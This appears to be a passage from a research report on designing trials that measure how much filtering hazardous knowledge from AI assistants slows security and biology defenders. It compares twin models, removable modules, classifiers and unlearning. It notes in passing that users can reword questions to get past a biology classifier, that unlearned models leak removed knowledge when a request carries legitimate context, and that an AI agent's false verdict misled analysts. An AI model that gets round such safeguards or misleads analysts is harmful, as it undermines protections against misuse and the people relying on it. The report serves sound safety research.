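*Beyond the Hype* (2025), by the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, tested a Dropzone AI assistant that investigates security alerts. The association says in its press release (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) that it randomly assigned the 148 participants. The participants, who had varying levels of experience, each investigated two simulated alerts, one about unauthorized access to stored data and one about repeated failed logins. The control group used standard tools from Amazon and Microsoft. The association scored participants' work against model answers written by experts.

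People with the assistant finished the first alert 45% faster and the second 61% faster. The press release gives accuracy improvements of 22% and 29%, but Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracy scores of 97% against 86% on the first alert and 85% against 81% on the second. Those scores imply improvements of about 13% and 5%. The two sets of figures may use different definitions of accuracy.

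Completeness, scored on seven investigative steps, fell from the first alert to the second by 29% in the control group and by 16% in the AI group. The smaller drop suggests that AI helps analysts resist fatigue. But the two alerts were different, so if everyone handled them in the same order, the second may have been harder to investigate fully without help.

Dropzone AI is a corporate member of the association and supported the project. The association says the company had no influence on the content. On *Beyond the Hype*, a page advertising the study, Dropzone AI promises independent data with "No vendor spin" but also describes the study as a partnership.

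### Smaller and more independent studies

Google tested AI-drafted incident summaries with 15 of its own security analysts, most of whom had over ten years' experience (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025, *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*). The analysts summarized randomly selected past incidents, writing about half of the summaries from scratch and editing drafts from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash for the rest. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Much of that time may have gone into reading about the incident, which the AI draft did little to shorten.

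Kramer and colleagues asked other analysts which of two summaries of the same incident was better. The analysts preferred the AI-assisted version 77% of the time and the original human one 11% of the time. When the AI worked alone, analysts found factual errors in 42% of the comparisons and missing details in 35%. Its summaries of malware incidents were the worst, and 62% of them lacked something important. These results suggest that counting correct facts, as Microsoft's trials did, would leave out much of what analysts care about.

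Reverse engineering, or finding out what a program does without its source code, is central to malware analysis. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, university researchers Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) observed 24 experts and 24 novices doing this work over 109 hours. With a language model, novices understood programs about twice as fast, which brought them up to the experts' level, but the experts hardly improved. Microsoft, by contrast, found a 22% time saving for professionals, though the tasks and models also differed. If experts gain nothing from an assistant on a task, filtering can slow them down only by making the assistant misleading or distracting.

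Studies that are independent of the seller are not always better designed. In a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, *Use of AI-based security tool assistance for improving the technical analysis*, Yusifbayli (2025) had nine analysts investigate incidents by hand and then with Microsoft's Copilot. The 42 investigations in each round took 1,140 minutes by hand and 469 with Copilot, a saving of 59%. But the incidents in the second round were the same as or similar to those in the first, so practice may explain some of the saving. Yusifbayli does not describe random assignment, and uses the analysts' own ratings to judge whether Copilot made their classifications more accurate.

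Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes a study of master's students. Those who used a language model were better at routine tasks such as spotting phishing, but gave less reliable answers when they had to match defenses to complex threats. They sometimes followed the model's wrong suggestions.

Other studies have observed analysts using AI at work without randomizing anyone. *LLMs in the SOC* (2025) describes analysts moving from occasional to routine use. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers worked as analysts in a security center while observing its new assistant. These studies can help a trial designer choose realistic tasks, but they cannot measure an assistant's effect.

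### Why these trials may overstate the benefits

| Trial | Comparison | How quality was scored | Who ran or supported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | Copilot or no Copilot | Multiple choice; a language model counted key facts | Microsoft, which sells Copilot |
| Bono and Xu | Copilot or no Copilot, other tools allowed | Multiple choice; a language model counted key facts | Microsoft |
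| Bono | Agent's verdicts, its queue order alone, or neither | Agreement with expert verdicts | Microsoft, which sells the agent |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Dropzone AI or standard tools | Scoring guide based on expert answers | Industry association, with support from Dropzone AI |
| Kramer and colleagues | AI draft or blank page | Other analysts' preferences | Google, which makes Gemini |

The company that sells an assistant benefits from a large effect, and it usually controls the tasks, the scoring and which results to emphasize. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes Microsoft's first trial as an unblinded evaluation by the seller that nobody has independently replicated. Microsoft has also used the results in advertising. Its leaflet *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot* calls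 them "astounding" and lists the tasks on which professionals were faster, but omits the one on which they were slower.

The choice of tasks probably matters most. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks closely matched Copilot's features, and that real work would match them less well. For example, the trial gave analysts a script to explain, but at work they would first have to notice that the script mattered.

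The comparison group can also perform worse in a trial than it would at work. Edelman and colleagues note that security professionals routinely work with dozens of tools, but Microsoft gave the professionals in its trial none of the tools they normally use. Some of Copilot's apparent benefit may come from replacing those missing tools. This would matter less in a defender trial, because people in both arms would have an assistant and could keep their usual tools.

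Other features of these trials could make the benefits look too small. Participants had little time to learn the new assistants, and the models are now old. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, without human help, on the reverse-engineering tasks from Basque and colleagues' study. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 were no more than one point worse than the best human analysts on a seven-point scale. An expert who gained almost nothing from the assistant in the original study might gain much more from one of these newer models.

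### What the trials establish for a defender trial

The trials by Microsoft and the Cloud Security Alliance show that it is practical to run trials with defenders, even though the true size of the benefit is uncertain. Researchers recruited more than 600 people across the trials, many of them working professionals, and timed and scored them on realistic incidents. They used simulated attacks or emails checked for private information, so participants did not need access to a real company's systems during an emergency. Working professionals have also taken part in trials with software developers. The gains in all these studies can help set a rough upper limit on how much productivity defenders might lose to filtering.

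The evidence for biological defenders is much weaker. None of these trials included biosafety officers, outbreak investigators or vaccine researchers, and the biology trials by Active Site, Scale AI and Anthropic were designed to study misuse. They provide no direct estimate of how much time an assistant saves biological defenders. A researcher planning a trial with these defenders would therefore have to begin with a pilot.

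None of the security trials varied the assistant's knowledge of hazards, either. Microsoft and the Cloud Security Alliance compared work with and without an assistant, and Bono varied how much of a single agent's work analysts saw. The trials therefore don't show how much of Copilot's 22% time saving depended on its knowledge of attack techniques.

In Microsoft's results, professionals saved the most time on incident summaries, for which the case records already contained most of the necessary information. A hazard-filtered assistant might do this almost as well, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use hazard information when someone supplied it. Copilot's only clear gain in multiple-choice accuracy was in script analysis, where an assistant has to recognize what an attacker's code does. Filtering would probably hurt performance more there, but only a defender trial could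 confirm this.

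## Building two assistants that differ only in hazard knowledge

Giving half the participants in a defender trial a commercial model from a developer that filters hazardous text heavily, and the other half one from a developer that doesn't, would not isolate the effect of filtering, because commercial models differ in too many other ways. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists results from a programming test on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. Fable 5.1, the previous version of Anthropic's model, scored 32.4%. Hazard knowledge probably explains little of these gaps, but any of them could make a malware analyst faster or slower.

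Suppose analysts take 20% longer with the filtered commercial model, a time ratio of 1.20. Filtering might account for a ratio of 1.05 and the model's general weakness for the rest (1.05 × 1.14 ≈ 1.20). The trial would produce the same result if filtering accounted for 1.25 and the filtered model were otherwise better (1.25 × 0.96 = 1.20). Control tasks, which don't need the filtered knowledge, would reveal a difference in general ability. But one model may also be better at biology or security for reasons unrelated to filtering, such as extra training in those subjects, and control tasks cannot separate that from the filter's effect.

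Researchers might not know how the two models differ in filtering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that model cards, the documents developers publish with their models, often omit how much data the developer filtered. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but none precisely described what they removed or how they checked the result. A defender trial therefore needs two assistants that researchers or developers have deliberately matched.

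### Twin models trained with and without filtering

The most direct solution is to train two models with the same architecture, one on all the data and one on filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues have released a set of such models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and trained on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). Filtering left less text, so the filtered models trained on a little of it twice. Chen and colleagues instead drew their filtered dataset from a larger pool, so both models in a pair trained on the same number of examples.

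Both groups used questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of hazard-related knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%. On the biology questions that models couldn't guess from the answer options alone, O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter lowered the score from 43.0% to 35.4%. When they hid the options and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer, the score fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, about the level of guessing. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, the score fell only from 44.9% to 43.2%. Chen and colleagues' filter lowered the hazard score from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on MMLU, programming or prose.

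The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above guessing, and the filter removed 2.9 of those points, which Chen and colleagues describe as a 33% reduction. For a trial, the 8.7 points matter more than the 33%. The unfiltered model was only slightly better than guessing, so a defender who lost access to its hazard knowledge would have lost very little.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, which keeps the harmless parts of a mixed article. They removed medical knowledge as a safe stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about a seven-thousandth of the training compute to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model, and about a thirtieth to match the document-filtered model. The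 token-filtered model scored no better than guessing on two medical exams. Its scores fell slightly in biology, the neighboring subject, and held steady elsewhere. A trial that included assistants filtered by each method could show whether token filtering reduces defenders' productivity less than document filtering does.

Researchers have also trained twins on protein data rather than text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes protein models of several sizes, with each size trained at several levels of filtering. According to the paper, nobody knows how well Evo 2, the DNA model that Brixi and colleagues trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, would have performed without its filter. Virologists could join a trial of Evo 2 today, but the trial would have no full-knowledge arm because there is no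 unfiltered twin.

Comparing twins measures the whole effect of filtering, including the loss of harmless text removed by mistake. But twins can also differ by accident. One of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored 54% on a test of predicting a passage's last word, while the unfiltered model scored 47%. The missing virology text is unlikely to explain that improvement. The researchers had replaced some of the removed documents with other scientific text, which may have helped, and training runs also vary by chance. The public twins also lack instruction training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Researchers would have to add it to both twins in the same way before a defender could use either.

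### One network with a removable part

Researchers can avoid accidental differences between the two assistants by training a single network and confining the hazard knowledge to a part they can switch off. The whole network serves as the full-knowledge assistant, and the network with that part switched off serves as the hazard-filtered one.

In ordinary training, a network predicts the next token in a text. The training program then works out a small correction to every parameter that would have improved the prediction. It derives these corrections from quantities called gradients, and normally applies all of them. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, apply only some of them, in a method called selective gradient masking:

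1. Before training, they reserve a small part of each layer for the topic they want to remove.
2. When the network reads text labeled as belonging to that topic, the program corrects only the reserved part.
3. When the network reads text that clearly belongs to other topics, the program switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
4. When the label is uncertain, the whole network trains normally.
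5. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. The resulting model was worse at predicting biology articles than models trained on filtered data, at any given level of general ability. The method also caused a small loss of general ability, equivalent to about 5% of the training compute.

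The method also works well despite labeling mistakes. In another test, Shilov and colleagues trained a network on English and Spanish stories, aiming to remove Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabeled. After they removed the reserved part, the network predicted Spanish only about as well as an ordinary model trained on less than a million tokens of it. Once the reserved part had begun to specialize in Spanish, unlabeled Spanish text mostly changed that part too.

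*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several topics at once. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), gives each layer a large core and small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialized code. Both the core and the virology module process virology papers. Training on these papers always updates the module, but in the paper's 800-million-parameter model it updated the core only half the time, at random, which concentrates the virology knowledge in the module. Training on general text always updates the core. A fifth of the time, it also switches on a randomly chosen module, so that the core learns to work with or without one.

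Researchers can switch each module on or off separately. A single trained network could therefore give a vaccine researcher an assistant that lacks only virology knowledge and a malware analyst one that lacks only cybersecurity knowledge. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that switching off modules had nearly the same effect as filtering the data at every model size.

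The two methods gave different results when Roland and colleagues labeled only half of the training text. With its modules off, the GRAM network predicted text on the removed topics as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. The filtered model matched an ordinary model after 85% of its training, because it had learned from all the hazardous text that the labels missed. This makes GRAM safer, but using it in a trial could exaggerate how much filtering reduces defenders' productivity. A developer's real filter will miss some hazardous documents, so an assistant with a module switched off may lack knowledge that a filtered one would have.

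A developer that already has a filtered model can also build the pair by freezing that model and training a small add-on, called an adapter, on the hazardous text. In Roland and colleagues' tests, adapters matched the results of filtering about as closely as GRAM did. But Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that models may learn a subject less well from later training than from seeing it during pretraining. If the full-knowledge assistant is weaker than it would have been with pretraining on the hazardous text, the trial will underestimate how much filtering reduces defenders' productivity.

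All these experiments measured how well models predict text, which is weak evidence of how an assistant behaves in conversation. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether instruction training would preserve the separation between core and modules. The training might spread hazard knowledge into the core, so researchers would need to retest both assistants afterward.

### One model with and without classifiers

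Anthropic already offers two assistants, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, that are the same underlying model. Anthropic attributes the gaps between their scores to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. On a test of scientific research tasks, for example, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for access to Mythos, so researchers could compare the two without training a model.

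Such a trial would measure how much blocking hinders defenders, because the blocked model still has the hazard knowledge. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes this kind of blocking. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Flagged requests went to a less capable model, Opus 5, and users could see the switch. In August 2026 Anthropic released a retrained classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks to Opus 5 by about 85% in its tests. People with everyday questions about health or school biology gained the most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic wrote that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

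Blocking and filtering would therefore slow a vaccine researcher in different ways. If Fable 5 passes her question about a viral protein to Opus 5, the answer comes from a model that reasons less well but may know a good deal about viruses. A hazard-filtered assistant would reason just as well as before but lack the facts. She can also try to get past a block by rewording her question, which wouldn't help with a model that never learned the answer. A classifier-blocked assistant is still worth testing in its own arm if the budget allows, because developers can choose between blocking and filtering and would benefit from knowing which hinders defenders less.

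Researchers could build a similar pair from an open model. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, put a special marker before hazardous sentences during training. They then taught the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker came before the answer, and to refuse them otherwise. Whoever runs the model controls the marker, so researchers could in principle supply it in only one arm. Without the marker, a 14-billion-parameter model refused 88% of open-ended hazardous questions, but also 30% of ordinary virology questions. This pair would isolate the effect of refusal, again with the knowledge intact in both arms.

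### Unlearning in a strong open model

Unlearning lets researchers start from a model that defenders would want to use. They download a strong open-weight model, keep the original as the full-knowledge assistant, and try to remove the hazard knowledge from a copy. Lee and colleagues did this to Qwen2.5-14B as a comparison for their own method, using RMU, which disrupts a model's internal activity on hazardous text. RMU lowered the WMDP biology score from 79.2% to 22.9%, slightly below the score expected from guessing. The average score on a set of harmless MMLU subjects, including biology and virology, fell from 79.7% to 72.7%. Another unlearning method, NPO, lowered that average to 50.3% and still left the WMDP biology score at 44.8%.

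Unlearning damages harmless knowledge, which is the main obstacle to using it in place of filtering. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, explains that defensive and offensive work share vocabulary and internal processing, so changes aimed at one spread to the other. On ordinary open-ended virology questions asked by Lee and colleagues, RMU reduced correct answers from 34.3% to 24.7%. That loss would directly affect a vaccine researcher, and a good filter might not have caused it.

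Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, found losses that standard tests miss. They used keywords from the removed material to generate harmless questions that the original models could answer. The unlearned models' answers to 75.2% of these questions received the lowest possible rating, usually because the answers were incomplete or gibberish. They also trained a program to search for failures on unrelated topics, where the rate reached 98.7%. Because the program kept the questions that produced the worst answers, the 98.7% figure shows that such failures exist but doesn't measure how often a defender would encounter them.

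Ronchetti tries to limit the damage by recording the patterns of internal activity that harmless questions rely on, then changing the model only in ways that preserve them. Accuracy on harmless questions closely matched to the hazardous ones stayed above 99%. But one version of the method lowered Gemma-3-4B's WMDP cybersecurity score only from 41.1% to 39.1%. Another version, applied to a different model, cut compliance with hazardous requests to 1.5%, but compliance rose to 15.8% when a legitimate scientific example preceded the request. A defender's requests nearly always come with legitimate context, so an unlearned assistant might still give her much of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

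An unlearned assistant could thus lead researchers to overestimate how much filtering slows defenders, because of the collateral damage, or to underestimate it, because of the leftover knowledge. Researchers could reasonably use one to rehearse a trial's procedures with a capable assistant, but not to estimate filtering's effect from the resulting time ratio.

### Why small models may mislead

| Pair | Hazard score, full knowledge | Hazard score, reduced | Harmless knowledge |
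|---|---|---|---|
| Twins with 6.9 billion parameters, strictest filter | 43.0% | 35.4% | MMLU fell from 44.9% to 43.2% |
| Anthropic's twins | 33.7% | 30.8% | No significant drop |
| Qwen2.5-14B, unlearned with RMU | 79.2% | 22.9% | Selected MMLU subjects fell from 79.7% to 72.7% |

The three hazard scores come from different selections of WMDP questions, so comparisons between rows are only approximate. Even so, the pairs that reproduce filtering most faithfully clearly had little hazard knowledge to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered one reached 50% on the standard WMDP biology test, then used their remaining compute for filtering experiments. More recent work is no larger. *DETER* (2026), which tests a method of actively suppressing a topic during training, again uses medicine as the stand-in and models with at most 1.03 billion parameters.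 The paper cautions that its results may not extend to real hazards or bigger models.

If both assistants are weak, a trial can find no difference between them because neither helps, which makes the filter look harmless. Suppose an analyst needs 10 hours to investigate an incident unaided and finds both assistants too poor to be worth consulting. She takes 10 hours with either one, so the time ratio is 1.00.

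A pair of larger models would probably differ more. Rathi and Radford found that the gap on removed topics widened as models grew, as did Roland and colleagues. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves at virology text mostly by learning ordinary language, which it can also learn from filtered data, while a large model learns more that is specific to virology. A time ratio measured with small twins would therefore tend to understate the loss for a large assistant. It is hard to estimate by how much, because Roland and colleagues trained each method only once at their two largest sizes and stopped at 5 billion parameters.

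Other effects could work in the opposite direction. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* discusses evidence that language models can infer knowledge from information scattered across innocuous text, and leaves open whether larger models need more extensive filtering. A stronger assistant may also be better at using documents to fill gaps in its knowledge. Researchers therefore can't assume that a result from small models holds for larger ones. A trial meant to guide a leading developer needs a pair of assistants at about the scale of that developer's models, which GRAM could produce from one training run instead of two.

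### Crossing filtering with document search

A filtered assistant may lose little if it can look up the information it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well when the prompt contained the answer, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of networks after removing the part reserved for hazardous knowledge. But O'Brien and colleagues' test was easy, because a nonexpert could have answered the questions from the same passage. At work, a vaccine researcher's assistant would first have to find the right paper among thousands, then perhaps reconcile it with several others.

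A trial can measure how much search helps by varying both whether the assistant is filtered and whether it can search a collection of documents, which gives four arms. The table shows invented typical times for a malware analyst's incident report.

| | Without document search | With document search |
|---|---|---|
| Full-knowledge assistant | 6.5 hours | 6.0 hours |
| Hazard-filtered assistant | 7.8 hours | 6.3 hours |
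| Time ratio | 1.20 | 1.05 |

The interaction is the amount by which search changes the effect of filtering:

Interaction = (filtered − full, with search) − (filtered − full, without search)

In this example, the interaction is (6.3 − 6.0) − (7.8 − 6.5), or −1.0 hour. Filtering slows the analyst by 1.3 hours when her assistant has no search and by 0.3 hours when it does, so search recovers 1.0 of the 1.3 hours. An interaction of zero would mean that filtering slows her by the same amount with or without search. A positive interaction would mean that search makes the slowdown worse, perhaps because the filtered assistant cannot identify which documents are relevant or trustworthy.

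Researchers can also express the interaction as one time ratio divided by the other, in this case 1.05 / 1.20, or about 0.88. They should choose between hours and ratios before the trial, because an interaction can appear in one but not the other. If search cut the analyst's time from 10 hours to 5 with the full-knowledge assistant and from 12 to 6 with the filtered one, the time ratio would be 1.20 with or without search, which means no interaction, but the hours lost to filtering would fall from 2 to 1.

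Search cannot restore the missing knowledge if the document collection also lacks the papers that the filter removed. The collection should therefore contain the dual-use literature that a vetted defender could legitimately consult, and it should stay the same throughout the trial. Participants in all four arms should keep their ordinary search engines and reference works. Some will paste papers into the prompt, which gives an assistant without search some of the same help. Researchers should record this rather than forbid it, because defenders would do the same at work.

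If search recovers most of the lost time, a developer could filter its model and give vetted defenders access to a restricted library, as O'Brien and colleagues propose. If search recovers little, defenders would need a full-knowledge model.

### What an arm without AI adds

Researchers can use the four arms to compare the assistants with one another, but to measure how much any of them helps, they need a fifth arm in which defenders use their usual tools without AI. Suppose analysts in this arm take 9.0 hours to write the incident report. With document search, the full-knowledge assistant saves 3.0 hours and the filtered one saves 2.7, so filtering removes 10% of the benefit. Without search, the savings are 2.5 and 1.2 hours, so filtering removes 52%. A developer may find these percentages easier to act on than time ratios of 1.05 and 1.20.

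The fifth arm also guards against false reassurance. If analysts with the full-knowledge assistant are no faster or more accurate than analysts without AI, the assistant has no measurable benefit that filtering could remove. This could easily happen with small twins, or on tasks like the reverse engineering in Basque and colleagues' study, where experts hardly gained from a language model. Finding the same result with both assistants would then not show how filtering affects work where AI does help.

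A no-assistant arm can show whether a filtered assistant is worse than none. Bono's phishing trial, in which an AI agent's false verdict misled analysts, suggests that this is possible. Comparing only the two assistants might show that filtering increases errors, but not whether the defender should switch the filtered assistant off.

Adding an arm without AI leaves fewer participants for the comparison between assistants, which is the main purpose of the trial. In a small trial, researchers could run that arm in the pilot instead and use it to drop tasks on which the full-knowledge assistant doesn't help.

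### Keeping the pair matched during the trial

Two matched assistants may no longer match if one changes after the trial begins. Researchers prevent this by version pinning, which means keeping the exact model, its instructions, safeguards and settings, and the software around it fixed for the whole trial. Recording the model's name is not enough. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology classifier without changing the model's name. If a trial had compared Fable 5 with another assistant that summer, participants would have worked under different conditions before and after the update.

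Researchers can also lose access to a model. According to the announcements Anthropic lists for its Mythos models, Mythos 5 was unavailable for a period, then returned for a set of US organizations after export controls ended. Two newer versions have appeared since. Researchers who run open-weight models on their own servers avoid these problems. Those who depend on a developer need it to agree to keep a fixed version available until the last participant has finished. They can also send both assistants the same test questions every day to catch unannounced changes. If a change is unavoidable, they should make it in all arms at once and record the date.

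The assistants should also refuse equally often, or the trial will mix the effect of refusals with the effect of missing knowledge. Giving both the same refusal training does not guarantee this. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

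Unequal refusal rates could hide a real loss of usefulness caused by filtering. Suppose the full-knowledge assistant identifies a piece of attack code but refuses to discuss it, while the filtered assistant fails to identify it and gives a vague answer. Neither helps the analyst, so the two arms look alike, even though the full-knowledge assistant could have explained the code. Because the participants are vetted professionals, researchers can set both assistants to answer legitimate defensive requests. Before the trial, they should send both a few hundred such requests and compare their refusal rates. If one refuses 2% and the other 10%, they should adjust the assistants and test again until the difference falls within a limit they chose beforehand.

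Researchers should not try to equalize how often the two assistants give wrong answers or admit ignorance. These differences are part of filtering's effect, even if they sometimes reveal to participants which assistant they have. Rathi and Radford's filtered models often gave fluent but false medical answers. A developer could train a filtered assistant to admit when it doesn't know the answer, which might save defenders a lot of time. Researchers would have to compare filtered assistants with and without that training to measure how much time it saves.

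## Choosing the tasks

Two assistants that differ only in the filter will look identical if none of the trial's tasks require the knowledge that the filtered one lacks. If every task requires it, the filter will seem to slow defenders far more than it does in an ordinary week. Researchers can avoid both errors by listing what defenders do, having independent experts rate how much each task depends on the filtered knowledge, and drawing tasks at random from across the list.

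### Listing what defenders do

Job analyses are a good place to start. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts 942 tasks in its NICE framework, a catalog of cybersecurity work. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses the framework to describe an incident responder's job, which includes triaging incidents, finding the causes of alerts, collecting traces of intrusions and writing reports. CISA expects responders to know about attack tools, malware analysis, privacy law and data backup. A filter might remove much of the text on attack tools but should keep the text on privacy law, so a single job can include both tasks that the filter affects and tasks that it doesn't.

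Work logs show what people ask an assistant to do. *LLMs in the SOC* analyzes 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at a security company sent to GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. About 31% were about understanding or writing computer commands, 22% about drafting or editing text, and 11% about code, scripts and search patterns. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries. A trial that used only such verdicts as tasks would test help that these analysts rarely requested.

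Logs have gaps, however. The company barred analysts from entering confidential data, and one enthusiast sent about 600 of the queries. People also don't ask for help they expect to be poor. In the interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), only a few security practitioners considered using language models for malware analysis, which probably depends on hazard knowledge more than most security work does. Researchers should therefore combine job analyses with logs and ask working defenders what is missing.

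Trial designers would probably have to build the task list for biological defenders from interviews and work diaries, because the existing biology trials used tasks designed to study misuse.

### Rating how much each task depends on the filtered knowledge

Suppose the researchers have 120 candidate tasks for incident responders. They could ask five experts who don't work for the developer to rate each task from 0 (needs none of the filtered knowledge) to 4 (nobody could do it well without that knowledge). The experts need a description of the topics the filter removed. They also need to see everything the participant will receive, because a task that comes with the relevant documents depends much less on the assistant's memory.

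The researchers should define the categories before they see any ratings. For example, they might call a task hazard-dependent if its median rating is 3 or more, a control task if the median is 1 or less, and borderline otherwise. Tasks on which the experts strongly disagree could also count as borderline. If this gives 18 hazard-dependent, 30 borderline and 72 control tasks, the researchers could draw eight tasks at random from each category.

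Borderline tasks matter because filtering can also weaken an assistant in subjects close to the filtered one, as it did in Rathi and Radford's models. A trial that used only tasks clearly inside or clearly outside the filtered subject would miss this loss.

Researchers should fix the categories before running both assistants on all 120 tasks. If they instead labeled as hazard-dependent the tasks on which the filtered assistant did worse, the trial would almost certainly find a loss, because they would be selecting every task on which that assistant happened to make a mistake that day. Once the categories are fixed, researchers can run this test to see how well the experts predicted where the filtered assistant would struggle. If the experts predicted badly, the researchers should report that and leave the categories unchanged.

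### Two worked task families

The table shows three tasks for security defenders and three for biological defenders, with invented ratings and a matching control task for each.

| Defensive task | Median rating | Matching control task |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a malicious script | 4 | Explain an ordinary maintenance script of similar length |
| Triage a security incident | 2 | Triage a set of reports about a network outage |
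| Judge the severity of a software flaw | 3 | Judge the urgency of a bug that slows a program down |
| Interpret a sample from an outbreak | 4 | Interpret a sample from a survey of harmless soil bacteria |
| Review a biosafety plan | 2 | Review the same laboratory's fire-safety plan |
| Assess a flagged DNA order | 3 | Check an order for a harmless plant gene against the customer's design |

In script analysis, an analyst receives a malicious script from an infected computer and writes down what it does and how to contain it. In triage, she receives a batch of alerts and decides which belong to the same intrusion and which to handle first. Triage depends partly on recognizing attacks and partly on local facts, such as which computer handles the payroll, so it gets a middling rating. In severity assessment, she decides how soon to fix a flaw, which depends on whether an attacker could realistically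 exploit it. Researchers could adapt Edelman and colleagues' script-analysis task instead of starting from scratch.

In the outbreak task, a public-health scientist receives laboratory results and patient histories from a cluster of cases, and reports the likely cause and which tests to run next. In the biosafety task, a biosafety officer looks for precautions missing from a laboratory's plan, and can find many of them in published rules. In the screening task, someone at a DNA synthesis company reviews an order that the screening software has flagged, and decides whether to approve it, question the customer or refer it to a specialist.

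### What control tasks reveal

Filtering should leave performance on control tasks unchanged. If the time ratio is 1.25 on hazard-dependent tasks and 1.00 on control tasks, the missing knowledge most likely caused the slowdown. If the ratio on control tasks is 1.10, the filtered assistant is also worse at work that the filter shouldn't affect.

The ratio of 1.10 could come from an accident of training that left the pair badly matched, or the filter may have removed so much text that it weakened the model in general. If it was an accident, the researchers could divide 1.25 by 1.10 and attribute the result, about 1.14, to the missing knowledge. If the filter weakened the model, the full 1.25 would be the filter's effect on defenders, and dividing would hide part of the harm. Training a second pair with the same filter would help show which explanation is right, since an accident is unlikely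 to repeat itself. If the researchers can't afford a second pair, they should report both figures.

A control task can reveal a mismatch between the assistants only if they help with it. If analysts find it quicker to read the maintenance script themselves, the ratio will be 1.00 however badly matched the assistants are. Control tasks should also include some close to biology and some far from it. An email-editing task would not reveal whether filtering had damaged an assistant's knowledge of ordinary microbiology, but the soil-bacteria task might.

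### How dilution changes the answer

Most of a defender's work doesn't depend on hazard knowledge, which dilutes the effect of filtering on the job as a whole:

Slowdown of the whole job = share of working time affected × slowdown on that share

Suppose 5% of an incident responder's time goes to hazard-dependent tasks, and filtering makes those tasks take 30% longer. The whole job then takes 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%, longer. In a 40-hour week, the two hours spent on those tasks become 2.6, a loss of 36 minutes.

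Researchers need to report both the 30% and the 1.5% because the figures have different uses. An employer deciding how many responders to hire needs the 1.5%, but a responder facing an unfamiliar attack needs the 30%, because hazard-dependent work tends to arrive all at once. If it takes up 60% of her time during a bad week, that week's work slows by 18%. Someone who only analyzes malware might lose a similar amount of time every week. A developer who quoted only the 1.5% would mislead readers, as would a critic who quoted only the 30%, even though both figures are accurate.

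The choice of tasks can put the average slowdown almost anywhere between zero and 30%. If half the tasks in a trial are hazard-dependent, and all the tasks take equally long, the average slowdown is 15%, ten times the figure for the real job. It is better to include plenty of hazard-dependent tasks, estimate the slowdown for each category separately, and weight the results by the share of working time each category takes up in the real job. A 24-task trial that copied the real mix would contain about one hazard-dependent task, far too few to measure the 30% slowdown on such tasks.

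Those weights are hard to find. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the costs and benefits of language models in security operations, reports that no standard method exists for measuring analysts' effort by task. It assumes, from practitioners' experience, that triage takes 20% of the time spent on an alert, analysis 50% and documentation 30%. These figures don't show how much of the work depends on hazard knowledge, so researchers would have to ask defenders to keep diaries. If the diaries put the hazard-dependent share between 2% and 15%, the whole-job slowdown lies between 0.6% and 4.5%, and the researchers should report that range.

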